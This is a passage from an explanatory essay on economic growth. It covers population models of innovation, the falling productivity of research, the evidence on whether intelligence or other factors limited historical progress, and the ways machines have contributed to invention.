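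He also allowed that crowding can make people poorer and that poor people may invent less. This effect would have to be very strong for a larger population to produce fewer ideas. With land's share at a third, each person's chance of inventing something would have to rise faster than the cube of income. In his model, this problem disappears over the long run because population grows in response to better technology and income stays where it was.

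Kremer accepted that, over short periods or between countries, institutions can affect invention more than population does. He also thought it plausible that research became more productive around 1800, for social reasons or because a group of related inventions arrived together. These replies defend the model as an account of the whole world over thousands of years, but they don't explain why the Industrial Revolution happened when and where it did.

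Population may not explain the start of farming either. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* attributes it to the changing climate at the end of the ice age, which led foragers first to settle and later to farm in villages. In this account, innovation began to produce further innovation only after that, and gradually stopped depending on climate shocks.

### When richer people have fewer children

The loop no longer works because better technology no longer makes the population grow faster. Kremer's fuller model includes this change. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves too quickly for births to keep up, income per person rises. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and they spend more on educating each child. Economists call this shift the demographic transition.

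World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The average number of births per woman fell from 5 in 1950 to 2.24 in 2025, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). The United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. In August 2026 they concluded that births had probably already fallen below the level that keeps population constant in the long run.

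Tom Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that, in models where ideas get harder to find, growth can speed up as long as more output leads to more people. If more output doesn't lead to more people, even steady growth requires the population to keep growing exponentially. These models can therefore explain a long acceleration followed by more than a century of steady growth in the richest countries.

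Population growth and economic growth do not match perfectly. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed roughly the same. A rising share of workers in research could have made up the difference, as in Jones's accounting, but only for a time.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asked what happens if population keeps shrinking forever. If population is constant, living standards keep rising, however slowly. If population falls by a fixed percentage every year, living standards approach a ceiling while the number of people approaches zero. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

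The ceiling exists because a shrinking population can do only a limited amount of research, however long it lasts. If research effort falls by 1 per cent a year, all future effort adds up to 100 years of work at today's rate. Suppose technology now grows by 1 per cent a year, λ is 1 and β is 3. All past research then equals about 33 years of work at today's rate, so future research can add three times as much and bring the total to four times its current level. Technology is multiplied by the cube root of four, a rise of about 60 per cent.

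With λ at 0.75 and β at 2, the eventual gain is about 90 per cent. Even in a simplified version of Romer's model, where ideas never get harder to find, income levels off at 2.7 times what it is today. With β at 2 or 3, technology takes roughly a century to get halfway to its ceiling.

Population might not fall forever. Jones mentions that groups with high birth rates could become a larger share of the population and that policy could raise fertility, although in his model a society that waits too long can no longer escape the decline. He also assumes in his calculation that research effort shrinks with the population, which would no longer be true if machines could do research.

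## How quickly do new ideas become harder to find?

The values of the difficulty parameter (β) given above, about 3 for the whole economy and 0.2 for computer chips, come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They compared the growth of technology with the amount of research behind it, for the American economy as a whole and for particular products, and found that research productivity was falling sharply nearly everywhere.

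### Counting researchers and results

Research productivity in this study is the yearly percentage growth of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers used to improve a product by 10 per cent a year and it now takes 2,000 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

Counts of the researchers working on a single product rarely exist, so Bloom and colleagues usually divide research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year when such workers earn $100,000 has 100 effective researchers. If its budget and the wage both double, it still has 100. Without this correction, research would seem to become less productive simply because growth raises wages. The method also gives more weight to more able researchers, as long as pay reflects ability.

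The number of transistors on a computer chip grew by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014. Over that period, the effective number of researchers at some thirty firms, including Intel and Texas Instruments, rose 18-fold. Transistor growth did not speed up, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Most other ways of measuring the research or its results give a fall of between 5-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel, which was a very young company in 1971, gives a 347-fold fall.

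| Field | Research effort rose | Research productivity fell |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn seed | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean seed | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Cotton seed | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Wheat seed | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved | 15-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease (years of life saved per clinical trial) | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Whole economy (TFP) | 23-fold | 41-fold |

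Research productivity fell by more than research effort rose in fields where progress slowed, such as wheat, and by less in fields where progress sped up, such as new drugs. The results for crops depend partly on which research is included. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, cotton research became more productive. Still, an essay published by the OECD describes other evidence, reviewed by Clancy, that technological progress in American farming has slowed. Changes in climate or pests don't easily explain the slowdown.

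The productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s, then began to decline. Bloom and colleagues also examined publicly listed companies and found roughly constant research productivity in only 3 per cent of them. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and found the same decline.

Using figures for the whole economy from the 1930s to the 2000s, Bloom and colleagues calculate that research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant. It grew by only 4.3 per cent a year, doubling about every 16 years, and total factor productivity growth fell by nearly half.

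### Why chips have a low β

The size of the fall in research productivity is a poor guide to β. If the duplication parameter (λ) is 1, dividing the idea production function by both A and L gives

research productivity = δ A^(−β)

Each 1 per cent rise in technology therefore lowers research productivity by β per cent. Economists estimate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology grows.

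For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year while technology grew by 35 per cent, so β is about 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by 5.1 per cent a year while technology grew by 1.5 per cent, which gives a β of 3.4, the value in the team's 2018 slides. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) quotes the published estimate as an exponent of −2.1 on A, which means a β of 3.1.

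Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though chips have a far lower β, because chips advanced much faster. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, while the number of researchers needed rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Keeping up the pace therefore took about 15 per cent more researchers with each doubling of transistors. In the economy as a whole, it takes 8.6 times as many researchers with each doubling of technology.

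Bloom and colleagues chose λ = 1 partly because economists do not agree on its value. At λ = 0.75, each β would be a quarter lower, but the returns to research, λ/β, would stay the same.

Comparisons between fields are inexact because β depends on the unit used to measure technology. If a thousandfold increase in transistors makes a computer only ten times as useful, usefulness grows a third as fast as the number of transistors, and the same research record gives a β of 0.6 instead of 0.2. TFP measures technology by its effect on the value of output, so part of the gap in β between chips and the economy comes from measuring their technology in different units.

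### Easy discoveries and long educations

One explanation for a positive β is that people make the easiest discoveries first. Crawford's *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* illustrates this with chips. When the features on a chip were a hundredth of a millimetre across, engineers could make progress by mechanising manual steps. Now that features are measured in nanometres, engineers have to cope with the randomness of individual atoms and with electrons tunnelling through barriers.

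The other main explanation is that, as knowledge accumulates, each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones whose growth models appear above) called this the "burden of knowledge". People can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for invention, or they can specialise, but then they need larger teams and find it harder to connect distant fields. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Benjamin Jones found evidence for this in data on individual inventors, who had become more specialised and more likely to work in teams.

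These explanations have different implications for machines. They can't make the easy discoveries that people have already made. But Crawford argues that machine researchers could escape the burden of knowledge, because people can copy a trained AI system without educating each copy from the beginning. If he is right, a β estimated from human researchers overstates the difficulty that machines would face, by an unknown amount.

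### Is the measure of ideas sound?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They also accuse Bloom and colleagues of inconsistency. The study measures medical progress in years of life because life expectancy rises in a roughly straight line, but it measures crop yields in percentages, although they rise that way too.

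The objection about transistors is more about the word "idea" than about β. When β is 0.2, the exponent on A is 0.8, so as chips improve, each researcher adds more transistors but raises the total by a smaller percentage. The 18-fold fall and the 64,197-fold rise follow from the same equation. Bloom and colleagues admitted that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" The charge of inconsistency is fairer, and is a good reason not to compare the medical results directly with the others.

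Guzey and colleagues also reject TFP as a measure of innovation. Bui's (2025) slides on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* summarise the paper's defence against doubts about measurement. In the cases it studies, research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate would also have had to double every 10 to 15 years without anyone noticing. If measured growth were too low by the same amount every year, it would still show that increase.

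This defence works well for the claim that research productivity fell, but it does not establish the value of β. If true growth had been a steady 2.5 per cent a year instead of the measured 1.5 per cent, the 2018 estimate of β for the economy would drop from 3.4 to about 2.

The choice of cases could also bias the results. Bloom and colleagues considered solar panels and genome sequencing, among others, but could not measure the research behind them. Bui suggests that research productivity might be rising in newer fields such as AI and gene editing. Inventing new kinds of product may also have stayed productive, as the fully endogenous models allow. Bloom and colleagues find this hard to believe, because firms would then be expanding every kind of research except the one that had stayed productive.

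### Harder to find, or harder to turn into growth?

Research productivity combines two steps, in which researchers produce ideas and firms then turn those ideas into growth. A more recent challenge, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025), studies the steps separately, using patents to measure ideas. Its data cover the patents of all American firms over 45 years.

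They found that patents per unit of research input have been rising. A 1 per cent increase in research input also raises the number of patents by at least as much as it used to. In the second step, output per worker still grows faster at firms whose patenting grows faster, and this relationship has been fairly steady. The growth that remains after allowing for patents has declined.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* considers what this would mean for AI. If falling research productivity were the main constraint on growth, the remedy would be more researchers, including artificial ones, but adding AI researchers might not fix a problem that lies elsewhere.

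Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms may now patent smaller inventions or file patents mainly to block competitors. The steady link between patents and growth is some evidence against this, because trivial patents should be followed by less growth. If that link really is steady, extra inventions would still raise growth about as much as they used to, even if they couldn't fix whatever else is holding growth back. Bloom and colleagues could also be right that growth per researcher has fallen, since Fort and colleagues mainly dispute why it fell, and therefore whether β measures how hard invention is.

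Some estimates for whole economies show almost no increase in difficulty. Almeida and colleagues report that Ang and Madsen studied 26 countries from 1870 to 2010 and estimated a β of about 0.02, after allowing for research being spread over more products as populations grow. Klüppel and Knott (2023) estimated values between −0.02 and −0.24, which would mean that past ideas make further growth easier. They too found that aggregate research productivity had declined, but suggested the causes were worse research practices inside firms and an imbalance between research and development.

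### Chess engines

Software offers some unusually good measurements of progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) includes chess engines among its case studies. These engines play so many games that their ratings measure their strength precisely, and volunteers develop the leading free engine, Stockfish, in public. A better engine needs less computing power to reach the same strength, so the reduction in computing power can serve as a measure of technology.

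Their estimate of λ/β for chess engines is about 0.8. If λ is 1, β is about 1.25, which is well below the value for the economy but six times the value for chips. Chess is a special case, though, because its rules never change and a programmer can test an idea by having two versions of the engine play thousands of games.

Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of other software and of AI algorithms also find diminishing returns when research labour is constant. But Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn that statistical techniques can't fully solve the problems of measuring research and choosing a model. They also cite two meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira. One found that the returns to a larger stock of ideas diminish only weakly, and the other that the returns to more research input diminish fairly strongly. This suggests that λ and β may both be lower than in calculations that set λ to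 1.

### What doubling research achieves

Permanently doubling research effort eventually raises technology to 2^(λ/β) times the level it would otherwise have reached. The table uses the estimates from Bloom and colleagues, with λ set to 1, and the estimate for chess engines.

| Field and measure of technology | λ/β | Doubling research multiplies technology by | Research needed to double technology |
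|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds (crop yields) | 0.21 | 1.16 | 28 times as much |
| Whole economy (TFP) | 0.32 | 1.25 | 8.6 times as much |
| Chess engines (computing power saved) | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 times as much |
| Listed firms (sales) | 0.91 | 1.9 | 2.1 times as much |
| Chips (transistors) | 5 | 32 | 1.15 times as much |

At a ratio of 1, technology doubles whenever cumulative research does, a dividing line that also matters in models where machines do the research.

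The fields look more alike when the gain is measured in years. If the number of researchers in a field permanently doubles, the field eventually gets ahead of its old path by as many years as its research effort would have taken to double anyway. If effort across the economy grows by 4 per cent a year, the lead is 17 years, during which technology would have risen by 25 per cent. Effort in chips grew by about 7 per cent a year, so the lead is about 10 years, but chips went through five doublings in that time.

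## Was intelligence the scarce input, or was it something else?

The idea production function combines all research effort into one quantity, so we can't tell from estimates of λ and β whether intelligence was the scarce part. To find out, researchers have looked at prehistoric tools, records of who discovered what and when, and the careers of unusually able people.

### Same brains, faster progress

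Human brains are no larger now than they were 20,000 years ago, and some groups at that time may have had larger ones. Hanson estimates that output now grows thousands of times faster than it did among hunters, so bigger brains can't explain the change.

Brain size is only a rough guide to ability. During the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries, a rise psychologists call the Flynn effect. They disagree about whether people became more intelligent or just more used to abstract puzzles. Meanwhile, American growth stayed at about 2 per cent a year. This is weak evidence against the importance of intelligence, because any gains in intelligence may have helped keep growth from falling.

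The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, attributes the acceleration of technological progress in the eighteenth century to a change in culture. Craftsmen had long known that certain techniques worked but not why, so they found them hard to improve. During the Enlightenment, European scholars came to believe that knowledge could make life better. They criticised one another's findings across borders, and their books, lectures and societies brought them into contact with craftsmen. Once people understood why a technique worked, they could see how to extend it. In Mokyr's account, progress sped up because Europeans shared more of what they knew and took more interest in using it, not because they became cleverer.

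The Industrial Revolution happened only once, so nobody can check whether it would have happened without the Enlightenment. Small societies offer more cases to compare.

### Learning from the best toolmaker

Kremer attributed isolated Tasmania's simple technology to its small number of inventors, while Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, attributed it to the small number of learners. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. Henrich argued that climate could not be the reason, because people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, used bows, barbed spears, fishing nets and sewn clothing.

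In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners surpass it through luck or experiment, and those few become the models for the next generation. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that one of them will do much better than the rest. In each generation, average skill changes by

b (0.577 + ln N) − a

where N is the number of learners, a is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and b is how much copies vary. Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(a/b − 0.577).

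Suppose a is eight times b for a difficult skill, such as making fishing nets. The skill then needs about 1,700 learners to survive. It improves in a pool of 4,000 and decays in a pool of 800, which is roughly Henrich's figure for Tasmania. If a is only five times b, as it might be for a simple stone tool, 83 learners are enough. So the model can explain why the Tasmanians lost complex tools while their stone tools got slightly better.

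Henrich assumes that cognitive ability is the same everywhere, so his model has to explain differences between societies in some other way. But ability could enter his equation through a, since more intelligent learners would presumably make smaller copying errors. Lowering a by twice b would cut the number of learners needed to maintain a skill by a factor of about seven. Henrich told Yong, in *United We Improve* (2013), that for making complex tools "it's better to be social than smart," which is a stronger claim than his equation supports.

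The archaeological case is also weaker than it first appeared. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) note that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best toolmaker around. In their simulations, skill is not linked to population size when children learn only from their parents.

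Evidence from other societies is mixed. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of European contact. They scored each tool by its number of working parts. According to the columnist Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as 1 and a baited crab trap as 16. Islands with more people had more tools and more complex ones. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found the same pattern in 40 farming or herding societies. Population accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of that in their total number of parts.

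Among hunter-gatherers, however, the risk of running out of food predicts toolkits better than population size does, according to surveys described in *Expanding the causal menu*. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause. Only two supported an effect of population size, and both were of food-producing societies. They suggest that even this effect could arise because larger societies have specialists, such as blacksmiths, who get more practice.

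### Experiments with groups

Laboratory experiments can vary group size alone. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes one by Maxime Derex and colleagues, who put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and had them draw arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. The team concluded that larger groups did better, but Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups did worse. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment with paper planes, in which designs improved over the generations when each participant could learn from one earlier participant, but not when they could learn from two or four. Too many examples may have overloaded participants' memory.

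A later experiment is more useful here because it also varied the ability to reason. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, gave players 45 minutes to combine simple items into tools and build a totem pole with them. Some players were bots that tried combinations at random.

| Average score | Alone | In a group of six |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 51 | 99 |
| People | 181 | 1,461 |

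Being in a group doubled the bots' scores but multiplied the people's scores by eight. Reasoning multiplied a lone player's score by about 3.5 and a group member's by about 15. So reasoning and learning from others each made the other more valuable. The best of the 60 people who played alone scored 1,250, less than the average for people in groups.

These results are evidence against crediting progress to social learning *instead of* intelligence. Because the bots did not reason at all, the experiment compares human reasoning with no reasoning and does not show what more intelligence would add.

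### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. If several people reach the same result at about the same time, earlier discoveries probably made it possible only shortly before. The timing of a discovery would then depend on existing knowledge, and any one discoverer would be replaceable.

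The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that duplication is normal, and that many discoveries seem to have a single discoverer only because rivals stopped work when they saw the result in print. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had four or more.

Duplicate discoveries are good evidence that few discoveries depended on one person, but much weaker evidence that the world had enough researchers, because a list of duplicates leaves out every discovery that people could have made and didn't. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this by imagining 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. On average, two people reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61, and four or more in about 19, which is close to Merton's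 counts. But nobody reaches for 368 of the apples. Researchers could therefore often duplicate each other's discoveries and still miss more than a third of those within reach.

Price's apples also give a rough idea of what extra researchers would achieve. Doubling the number of people to 2,000 raises the number of apples picked from 632 to 865, or by 37 per cent. In the idea production function, that corresponds to a duplication parameter (λ) of about 0.45. With a million people the number rises only to 1,000, and nobody can pick more until new apples grow. If discoveries work like this, existing knowledge limits how much a sudden influx of researchers can discover at once. How fast they progress after that depends on how quickly each discovery brings others within reach.

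Merton thought genius mattered even though discoveries were duplicated. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had made at least 32 discoveries that other scientists also made independently. There were some thirty of these scientists, a few of them famous and others almost unknown. Kelvin could be replaced, but only by many people, which fits the standard model's assumption that enough ordinary researchers can match an outstanding one. However, lists of duplicated discoveries can't show how many discoveries only one person was able to make, because nobody else would have duplicated them.

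### Inventions that came late

Some inventions came long after people had everything they needed to make them. Weavers passed the shuttle through the threads by hand for thousands of years before John Kay patented his flying shuttle in 1733. It let a single weaver send the shuttle across a wide cloth by pulling a cord, and it could be made with little more than wood and string. Bernard Sadow applied for a patent on a wheeled suitcase in 1970, the year after the first Moon landing.

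Hindsight can make an invention look easier than it was. The bicycle seems simple, but the first two-wheeler, which Karl von Drais built in 1817, had no pedals, and a comfortable bicycle needed steel tubes, ball bearings, a good chain and decent roads. The flying shuttle is a more convincing example of a late invention, because neither a shortage of able people nor a lack of earlier knowledge can easily explain the delay.

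The historian Anton Howes thinks the scarce input was the habit of looking for improvements. He studied the lives of more than a thousand British innovators and found that most had been in contact with other innovators before innovating themselves, which suggests that the habit spread from person to person. If he is right, more minds could still have helped, because someone would have looked for ways to improve the loom sooner. Machines that could examine every routine task for possible improvements might find many that people have overlooked.

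More minds would help less if the problem was a lack of incentive. Weavers who feared for their livelihoods opposed Kay's shuttle, and manufacturers used it without paying him. Department stores at first turned down Sadow's suitcase. People may have had similar ideas earlier and found no reason to pursue them, and such ideas rarely leave a record.

### What exceptional people add

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The contestants are teenagers, and all of them face the same six problems regardless of country, so their scores are comparable. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications later and 4.3 per cent more citations. Over the 26 points between an average score and a perfect one, this adds up to about twice as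 many publications and three times as many citations.

The differences were far larger at the very top. Among people who took a doctorate in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the field's best-known prize, as graduates of the ten leading programmes. Part of this gap arises because at most four people win the medal every four years. With so few winners, a modest advantage in ability can greatly increase someone's chances of winning without increasing their contribution to mathematics by as much.

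Ability was not enough by itself. Olympiad contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. This may be because they trained harder for the contest or chose careers outside mathematics. If contestants from all poorer countries had published at the rich-country rate, all Olympiad contestants together would have produced about 10 per cent more papers. Agarwal and Gaule think their figures understate the disadvantage of being born in a poor country, because anyone who reaches the Olympiad has already overcome many obstacles.

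Finland has data on a broader group, because its army tests recruits' intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes a study of who becomes an inventor, by Philippe Aghion and three co-authors. IQ was the best predictor, accounting for 66 per cent of the variation that their model captured, while parents' education accounted for 16 per cent. Parents' education mattered most for who became a doctor or lawyer. The 66 per cent is a share of what the model could explain, not of all the differences between inventors and other people. Agarwal and Gaule describe the correlation between these test scores and becoming an inventor as relatively weak.

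Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues used data on 1.45 million Finns to study why the children of richer parents are more likely to invent, in a follow-up titled *2022 Klein Lecture Parental Education and Invention*. Much of the link disappeared once they accounted for the parents' education.

Family background matters in the United States too. Alexander Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues found that children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Differences in early test scores explained relatively little of the gap, but growing up around inventors made children more likely to become inventors themselves. Bell and colleagues called the missing inventors "lost Einsteins". *The Next Einstein Could Be From Anywhere* reports their estimate that American innovation could quadruple if women, minorities and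 children from low-income families invented at the same rate as men from high-income families.

Using Jones's elasticity of one third, if the whole world could quadruple its research effort in this way, income per person would eventually rise by about 59 per cent. This large gain would come from people who already exist and have ordinary human brains, but who lacked the opportunity to use their ability. However, the gain is only possible if research is short of able people, so the estimate also supports the view that talent limits progress.

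A star scientist's contribution is hard to measure because good scientists tend to work with each other. In 2010, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang addressed this problem by studying 112 leading life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The loss was mostly among co-authors who worked on similar ideas, whether or not they worked nearby, which suggests that losing the star's ideas mattered more than losing access to their laboratory or connections.

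By contrast, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2019 that after a star scientist died, scientists who had never worked with the star published more in the star's field, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. These outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star. An exceptional scientist can therefore speed up collaborators' work while holding back people with different ideas, so the net effect on the field is uncertain.

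### The case that intelligence is not the main limit

The philosopher Magnus Vinding describes two simple models of growth. In one, the cognitive ability of individuals is by far the main limit on progress. When machines surpass people in enough abilities, that limit disappears, and the economy might double every few months or weeks. In the other, cognitive ability is one limit among many, along with manufacturing, energy and specialised equipment. Surpassing human ability then removes only one limit, and growth continues much as before.

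Vinding presents the models as the ends of a spectrum and finds the second more plausible. One reason is that technology advanced while human brains stayed the same. Another is that computers have been vastly better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet world economic growth slowed from over 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s. Vinding considers each piece of evidence weak by itself. The slowdown is especially hard to interpret because the first model predicts a growth explosion only after machines surpass people in enough abilities, and machines that could multiply but not invent had not reached that point. Slower population growth and the rising difficulty of finding ideas could also have hidden any benefit from computers.

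In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that people already have more collective cognitive ability than ever before, and that growth depends on building things in the physical world. His main example is a poor city without clean water. Engineers know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, unionised workers fear losing their jobs, the finance minister has other priorities, and armed gangs make money by reselling water. A superintelligent machine might identify all these obstacles and still be unable to remove them.

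The example is persuasive about the spread of existing technology, which most poor countries need to grow. It is less relevant to invention, which matters more to a country that already uses the best technology available and can't get richer by copying others. The size of humanity's collective ability also doesn't show that more would be useless. If ideas keep getting harder to find, the world could have more researchers than ever and still not have enough.

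Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, made a related argument in the Taipei Times in 2026 against Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. He argues that invention is a chain with weak links, and that a new drug helps nobody until it has passed clinical trials and a factory can produce it. He also stresses knowledge that nobody has written down. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to see Henry Ford's factories because blueprints could not show them how Ford organised production. Rivals later found Toyota's methods hard to copy for the same reason.

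Frey adds that people would become unnecessary only if a machine could outperform people who use it, not just people working alone. His example is Go. In 2023, seven years after a program beat the champion Lee Sedol, researchers showed that an amateur could reliably beat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions.

Frey's argument is a good one against the claim that such machines would be "the last invention". It is still compatible with a large acceleration, and he accepts that they might make expertise cheaper and experiments faster. Unwritten knowledge slowed the spread of Ford's methods but did not stop it, because the visitors learned by watching and trying. Whether machines could learn the same way depends on their abilities, not on a fixed limit to what intelligence can do.

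### An input that hardly varied

Suppose a farmer gives every field the same amount of water but different amounts of fertiliser. The fields with more fertiliser produce more, and fertiliser explains all the differences in their harvests. More water could also increase the harvest, but the farmer can't tell from these fields because they all got the same amount.

Arguments from the historical record have the same problem. Over the last 20,000 years, knowledge, population and institutions changed enormously, while human intelligence changed little. Those three changes would therefore explain nearly all of the acceleration even if greater intelligence would have sped up progress a hundredfold. Archimedes and Newton may have been equally able, and Newton achieved more partly because he built on eighteen more centuries of work. That comparison shows the value of accumulated knowledge, but not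 what a mind far more able than either would have done in Newton's place.

The same lack of variation means that history also can't show that greater intelligence would have a large effect. Comparing people with other species covers a wider range of intelligence. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours and have never built up technology over generations the way people have. But people also learn from one another far better than chimpanzees do, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of social learning. And people with modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so whatever advantage their brains gave them was not enough for rapid progress.

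The Olympiad results are the most direct evidence on the benefits of greater ability within the human range. All the contestants were far above average, yet those with higher scores went on to achieve more, and points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones. The benefits of ability therefore do not seem to stop near the top of the human range, at least in mathematics, which needs little equipment and few experiments.

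## Have tools ever been inventors?

The historical record can show little about what happens when machines invent unless they have already done so. If they have been inventing for decades, the record includes their effect, which must have been small. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that machines before AI did not invent. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay about his 2024 book *Nexus*, he says AI differs from everything before it because it can decide things and "create ideas by itself". He contrasts it with Gutenberg's press, which printed Bibles but could not write a commentary on one. In an interview quoted by Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he says that every previous technology was a tool in human hands, while AI may eventually decide "even which new AIs to develop".

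Harari uses "tool" only for things that don't make decisions, so by his definition a tool can't be an inventor. The factual question is what machines have contributed to inventions, whether or not we call them tools. His phrase "by itself" could mean that nobody supplied the answer or that nobody even asked the question.

### Four roles

| What the machine does | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
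| Helps a researcher observe, calculate or build | Have the idea and work it out | A microscope |
| Performs a whole step of research | Choose the problem and do the other steps | A program that predicts a protein's shape |
| Produces a complete invention for a goal that people set | Choose the goal and judge the result | A program that turns a conjecture into a finished proof |
| Chooses the goal as well | Decide whether to use the result | Harari's coffee machine |

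In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harari says he would call a coffee machine "really an AI" if, without being asked, it invented a drink no human had thought of and prepared a cup.

These roles have different effects in the idea production function. A microscope makes biologists more productive. This raises δ and therefore the level of technology, but not its long-run growth rate. A machine that takes a problem and returns an invention adds to research effort, L. People can keep building such machines after the number of human researchers stops growing.

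### Instruments and methods of inventing

Most research tools in history belong in the first row of the table. In the 1670s, Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria through his lenses, but he had to decide to look, and he had to work out that the moving specks were alive. Machine tools helped inventors build what they had already designed. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but it leaked steam until John Wilkinson's boring machine could cut a round enough cylinder.

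Machine tools have made the parts for better machine tools for more than two centuries. People supplied the new designs in every round of this feedback loop.

Computers began to perform whole steps of research. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, and a computer checked them all, which would have taken far too long by hand.

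A tool can greatly change invention while doing very little of the inventing. The economist Zvi Griliches made this point about hybrid corn in 1957. Breeders fertilised each corn plant with its own pollen for several generations to get uniform but weak lines, then crossed two of these lines to get unusually productive offspring. No single hybrid suited every climate, so breeders had to repeat the work for each region, and farmers in Alabama got suitable seed about a decade after farmers in Iowa. Griliches therefore called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". The method helped people invent but did not invent anything itself, since people still chose which plants to cross and which offspring to keep.

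Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied this idea to AI in 2018. They distinguished two properties of a technology. It can be useful across many industries, as electric motors are, and it can be a method of inventing, as hybrid breeding is. Few technologies have both. One example is the optical lens, which improved people's sight through spectacles and gave scientists the microscope and the telescope.

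Cockburn, Henderson and Stern argued that deep learning, in which large neural networks learn patterns from data, has both properties too. Much research is a search through a huge number of possibilities, such as molecules that might work as drugs, where testing them all would be too expensive. A neural network trained on past results can predict which candidates are worth testing. The same technique works on molecules, materials and medical images, so an improvement in it could help many fields at once. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern also found, from scientific papers and patents, that work on learning systems had grown quickly since about 2009 and had shifted towards applications in other fields.

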